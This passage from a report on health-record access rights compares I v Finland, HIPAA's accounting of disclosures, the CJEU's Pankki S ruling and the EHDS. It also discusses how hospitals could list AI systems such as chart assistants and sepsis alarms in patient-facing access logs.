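3. If the hospital had limited access to the staff treating her, or logged everyone who opened the file, she would have been in a "less disadvantaged position" in court.
4. A right to claim compensation afterwards was not enough, because the Convention requires "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access in the first place.

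The court awarded her €8,000 for distress, €5,771.80 for the hospital's legal costs and €20,000 towards her own. It rejected her claims for lost earnings and for the sale of her home.

The judgment makes it much harder for a public hospital in Europe to defend itself by citing a patient's lack of proof when the proof is missing because the hospital kept no log. It does not give every patient a right to a copy of the log. It binds states, and it relied partly on a Finnish statute that the hospital had broken.

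### The American accounting of disclosures

A nurse in Ohio with the same suspicion would probably have a harder time. Under 45 CFR 164.528, patients can ask for an accounting of disclosures, a list of certain releases of their PHI over the previous six years. For each release, the hospital must give the date, recipient, purpose and a brief description of the information. The hospital generally has 60 days to provide the list, and the first one in any twelve months is free.

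The accounting would not tell the Finnish nurse which colleagues had opened her chart, because HIPAA defines a disclosure as a release outside the organisation and counts a colleague's access as a "use". The accounting also leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, which excludes most disclosures involving AI. For example, when the chart assistant sends a patient's record to the supplier's servers to write a summary for the surgeon, the accounting omits this disclosure because its purpose is treatment.

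Some uses of AI would appear on the list. If a review board waived authorization for a study that trained a model, the hospital has to account for the disclosure. When a study involves 50 or more people, the hospital may instead give the patient a list of research protocols with contact details (Federal Register, 2011). The patient then learns which studies might have used their record, but not whether any of them did. Unlawful releases also belong on the list, such as a chart that a nurse pasted into a consumer chatbot, but the hospital can list only the ones it finds out about. Disclosures of de-identified data and limited data sets don't have to be listed.

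Hall Render's *Health Care Privacy Law Takeaways for a Compliant 2026* (2026) reports that patients' requests for the access log itself were a recurring source of confusion in 2025 and put real strain on hospitals' compliance staff. The law firm, which advises health care providers, argues that HIPAA does not oblige them to hand over the log. It says the right of access covers medical records, billing records and other records the provider uses to make decisions about the patient, whereas an audit log is the output of a security system and contains no medical information.

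That reading is reasonable for an ordinary access log but less convincing for an AI event log that contains the summary a surgeon relied on. Hall Render also accepts that a hospital may have to produce its logs in a lawsuit, so a patient may have to sue before seeing the evidence that would show whether the case was worth bringing.

### The access report that never came

Congress tried to widen the accounting in 2009. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act removed the exception for treatment, payment and operations when a disclosure goes through an EHR, and gave patients the right to a list of these disclosures covering three years. Congress left the details to HHS, which had to weigh patients' interest in knowing against the burden on hospitals.

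HHS asked for views in 2010 and received about 170 responses, mostly from the organisations that would have to comply. According to the Federal Register, over 120 respondents expected substantial burdens and over 80 saw little or no benefit to patients. More than 90 organisations had received fewer than 20 requests for an accounting since 2003, and almost 30 had received none.

These numbers are weak evidence that patients don't care who has seen their records, because the accounting they could request left out the entries of most interest, those showing improper access by staff. Some organisations reported that patients withdrew their requests when they learned this. More patients might ask for a complete list.

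The responses also showed that a complete list might be easier to produce than the one Congress had ordered. EHR systems generally could not distinguish uses from disclosures. But most of their logs already recorded who had opened which record, when, and in which part of the system, and keeping the logs for three years would add little work.

In May 2011 HHS proposed an "access report" that would have listed everyone, inside or outside the hospital, who had opened a patient's electronic record. It would have given the date, the time and, if available, the person's name, but not their reason for opening the record.

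Hospitals and insurers strongly opposed the proposal. They argued that a large hospital has many separate systems, with logs that technicians designed for their own use. Merging these logs would be expensive, they said, and the result could run to thousands of lines that few patients would understand. They also worried about giving staff names to angry or violent patients. In 2013 an advisory committee recommended that HHS start with a narrower list of disclosures to outsiders, and in 2018 HHS announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

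HITECH allowed HHS to postpone the wider accounting until 2016 at the latest, but the department has never issued the rules needed to put it into practice. In 2024 HHS created a similar right for addiction treatment records but suspended it until the HIPAA rule changes.

According to GAO, HHS aimed its November 2026 Privacy Rule amendments at care coordination and patients' access. The amendments do not appear to end the wait. The new definition of an EHR that Pennic describes could still help, because the 2009 duty applies only to disclosures through an EHR. A hospital should check the amended text of section 164.528 before it tells a patient that nothing has changed.

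Even the wider accounting would not have helped the Finnish nurse, who suspected her colleagues. Hall Render point out that it would cover disclosures to outsiders but not internal use.

### What Pankki S lets people learn

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data and information about how an organisation uses that data. The article does not mention logs, so the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide whether it covers them. The court ruled on this in *Case C-579/21* (2023), known as *Pankki S* after the Finnish bank involved.

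The man who brought the case was both an employee and a customer of the bank. In 2014 he learned that other staff had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. He doubted that they had a lawful reason, and in May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank explained that it had been checking for a possible conflict of interest between him and a customer he advised, but it refused to name the employees.

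According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-579/21* (2023), people are entitled to learn when and why an organisation looked at their data. The right applied in this case even though staff had looked at the data before the GDPR took effect, because the request came afterwards. Each consultation is a use of personal data, so an organisation may have to provide information from its log to let people check when and how often their data was consulted.

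The GDPR entitles people to know the recipients of their data, but the court held that employees who act on their employer's instructions are not recipients. A person can learn employees' names only if this is essential to exercise the person's own rights effectively, and the employees' rights must also be taken into account. Matheson's *CJEU Provides Further Guidance on Scope of the Right of Access* says a person may need the names, for example, to check whether the data was used lawfully, or when employees accessed it without acting on instructions.

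A patient who suspects that a neighbour on the hospital's staff has looked at their record usually needs the name of whoever opened it to show that the neighbour was not acting on instructions. The hospital may reply only that staff opened the chart "for treatment", a reason its software fills in automatically. The patient can complain to the supervisory authority, which can examine the names itself, but that takes time.

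Clemens' *Insight into personal data processing includes log files* explains that, according to Denmark's data protection authority, an organisation should normally name an employee who accessed someone's data if that person gives a specific purpose for wanting to know. It may withhold the name if the person only wants general access to the log, or if an assessment of the case shows that naming the employee would violate that employee's rights. For example, a patient who asks whether a former husband opened the chart has a specific purpose, and the hospital could answer without naming anyone else.

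Also, patients can use this right only while the log exists. If the Lyon hospital deletes its entries after a year, as French guidance allows, a patient who becomes suspicious more than a year after someone opened the record cannot learn who it was.

### Article 9 of the European Health Data Space

The EHDS will give patients a right designed for health records. Under Article 9 of the regulation, they can find out about any access to their data through a "health professional access service" in the context of care. This includes an emergency override of restrictions the patient has set. The information must include at least:

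- the healthcare provider or other individuals who accessed the data
- the date and time
- which data they accessed.

Patients will get this information free of charge and without delay through an online service, and each entry must stay available for at least three years. The right includes automatic notifications of access. Countries may restrict the right in exceptional circumstances, if there are factual indications that disclosure would endanger the health professional's vital interests or rights, or the patient's care.

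A psychiatric hospital might use this exception to protect a doctor whom a patient has threatened. Because the exception depends on the facts of the case, the hospital could not use it to hide every doctor's name on the grounds that some patients are dangerous.

The main weakness of this right is that "healthcare provider" can mean the whole hospital. The logging component that EHR makers must include will record the individual who opened the data, but on a plain reading a country could show the patient only "Lyon hospital". That would reveal access by a hospital the patient had never visited, but not whether a neighbour who works at the hospital where the patient is treated had opened the record. The patient would then have to request the name under the GDPR.

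It is also uncertain how much access inside a hospital the article covers. A health professional access service is a service, supported by an EHR system, that lets professionals access the data of people they are treating. A hospital's own chart viewer seems to fit this description, but a manufacturer might argue that the term means only the services that countries set up for exchanging records between providers.

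### What national portals show

Some countries already let patients see who has viewed their records. Estonia's national health portal names each professional who has viewed a patient's data in the central health system. A patient who does not recognize a name can ask the institution for an explanation or complain to the data protection inspectorate, which has fined health workers for opening records without good reason.

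Finland's national patient service, MyKanta, has generally shown patients which organisations obtained their data through the national system, but not which employees opened it. Patients can request the names from the provider. Finnish law entitles them to learn who has used their data and on what grounds, though normally only for the previous two years. A nurse in I's position today would therefore have a direct way to ask. Norway's portal, Helsenorge, lets people see who has opened their summary care record, a short national record of important facts such as allergies and medications.

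Well over two million people a year have used MyKanta in Finland, a country of about 5.6 million. But that total includes everyone who logs in, most often to see prescriptions and test results, and published figures on how many open the access list are hard to find. A 2022 survey of more than 29,000 portal users in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Estonia was mainly about reading health records online rather than checking who had viewed them. No large study seems to have followed what patients do after they find an unfamiliar name on the list.

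In the American responses from 2010, some organisations reported that a worry about a particular person or incident had prompted the request. If that holds elsewhere, most people will rarely open the list but a few will need it badly, so a low number of visits would be a poor measure of its value.

### What the patient would learn about the assistant

Suppose the patient whose summary wrongly listed warfarin wants to know who or what has read the chart.

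| Who or what read the chart | Ohio | Lyon | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon | Not in the accounting, because the access was internal | The date and purpose; the name only if the patient needs it to exercise their rights | No clear right |
| The supplier | Not in the accounting, because the purpose was treatment | Yes, as a recipient of the data | Perhaps from the consent form |
| The model and its version | No | No clear right | No clear right |
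| The sepsis alarm's checks | No | Dates and purpose under the GDPR; the EHDS may not cover them | No clear right |

The patient in Lyon has a stronger right to learn the supplier's name than the surgeon's. The supplier is a separate company, so it counts as a recipient even though it works on the hospital's instructions. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that people who ask are entitled to the recipients' actual identities, not just categories such as "IT companies", unless the organisation cannot identify the recipients or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

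Patients have a harder time finding out about the model because it is neither a person nor a company. The GDPR requires meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions, but a summary that a surgeon reads and checks is unlikely to qualify. Article 9 of the EHDS has a similar gap. If the surgeon uses the assistant, the access list may show the hospital or the surgeon but not the software. The sepsis alarm runs without a health professional opening the record, so a hospital could argue that the alarm's checks are not access through a professional's service.

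Egypt's Law 151 lets patients ask any organisation that holds their data to show it to them. The organisation must reply within six working days and may charge up to EGP 20,000. However, the law does not expressly entitle patients to learn who has viewed their data. A hospital's register of disclosures could provide part of that information, but the law does not clearly entitle patients to see the register.

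Egypt's breach rules may help more, because the hospital must tell the patient about any unauthorised access even if the patient hasn't asked. But the hospital can only report access it has noticed, and an access list would let the patient notice it first.

### Staff names and long lists

Access lists can endanger both staff and patients. A patient who has become fixated on a nurse could learn the nurse's full name, and a patient's violent relative might read the list over the patient's shoulder. A controlling husband who has his wife's password could learn from an entry that she went to a clinic for victims of domestic violence. A hospital should let patients hide such entries from the portal and ask for them in person.

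These dangers justify care with names, but not hiding the whole list. A role and a department often reveal enough. The applicant in *I v Finland* worked in the eye clinic and was a patient at the infectious disease clinic, so an entry for "nurse, eye clinic" would have been suspicious even without a name, unless she was also having her eyes treated. The hospital could show the role and department to every patient, and give the name to those who explain why they need it, unless there is evidence that this would put the employee at risk.

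AI makes the complaint about unreadable lists much stronger. The Michigan logs that Fabbri and LeFevre studied averaged about 36 accesses per patient in a week. An alarm that checked an inpatient every five minutes would add:

12 × 24 × 7 = 2,016 entries a week

Human staff would then account for fewer than 2% of the lines. Inpatients probably have more than 36 accesses by staff, but the alarm's accesses would still far outnumber those. A patient looking for a neighbour's name might give up before finding it.

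The hospital can solve this by grouping the entries. The American accounting already allows something similar. For repeated disclosures to the same recipient for the same purpose, the hospital describes the first in full, then gives the number or frequency and the date of the last. The alarm's 2,016 checks could become one line with the supplier's name, the kinds of data, the purpose, the dates and "every five minutes". Access outside that pattern, such as the alarm opening a psychiatric note, should get its own line. The hospital should keep the separate entries for patients who ask for them.

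When someone uses the chart assistant, each line of the access list should name both the software and that person's role. Otherwise the patient would see that a surgeon opened fourteen documents in a second and might reasonably suspect snooping. If both are listed, the patient can see that the assistant read all fourteen to answer one question, and can ask why a question about a wrist needed a psychiatric note.

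It is less certain whether such lists deter staff. In the American email trial, employees rarely snooped again after the hospital told them it had noticed. A list that patients can read might work in the same way, since a snooper would know that the patient, who is the person most likely to recognise them, could be checking. But nobody seems to have tested this in a trial, and staff who think patients never check may not be deterred.

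Showing patients who has opened their records could also either raise or lower their trust. Patients may be alarmed to find forty strangers on the list after a short stay, even though most were laboratory staff, pharmacists and clerks doing their jobs. Some will complain, and the hospital will have to answer them. A short explanation beside each role would prevent many of these complaints. Patients who still object may have found something the hospital ought to change, such as a login that lets every clerk open every chart.
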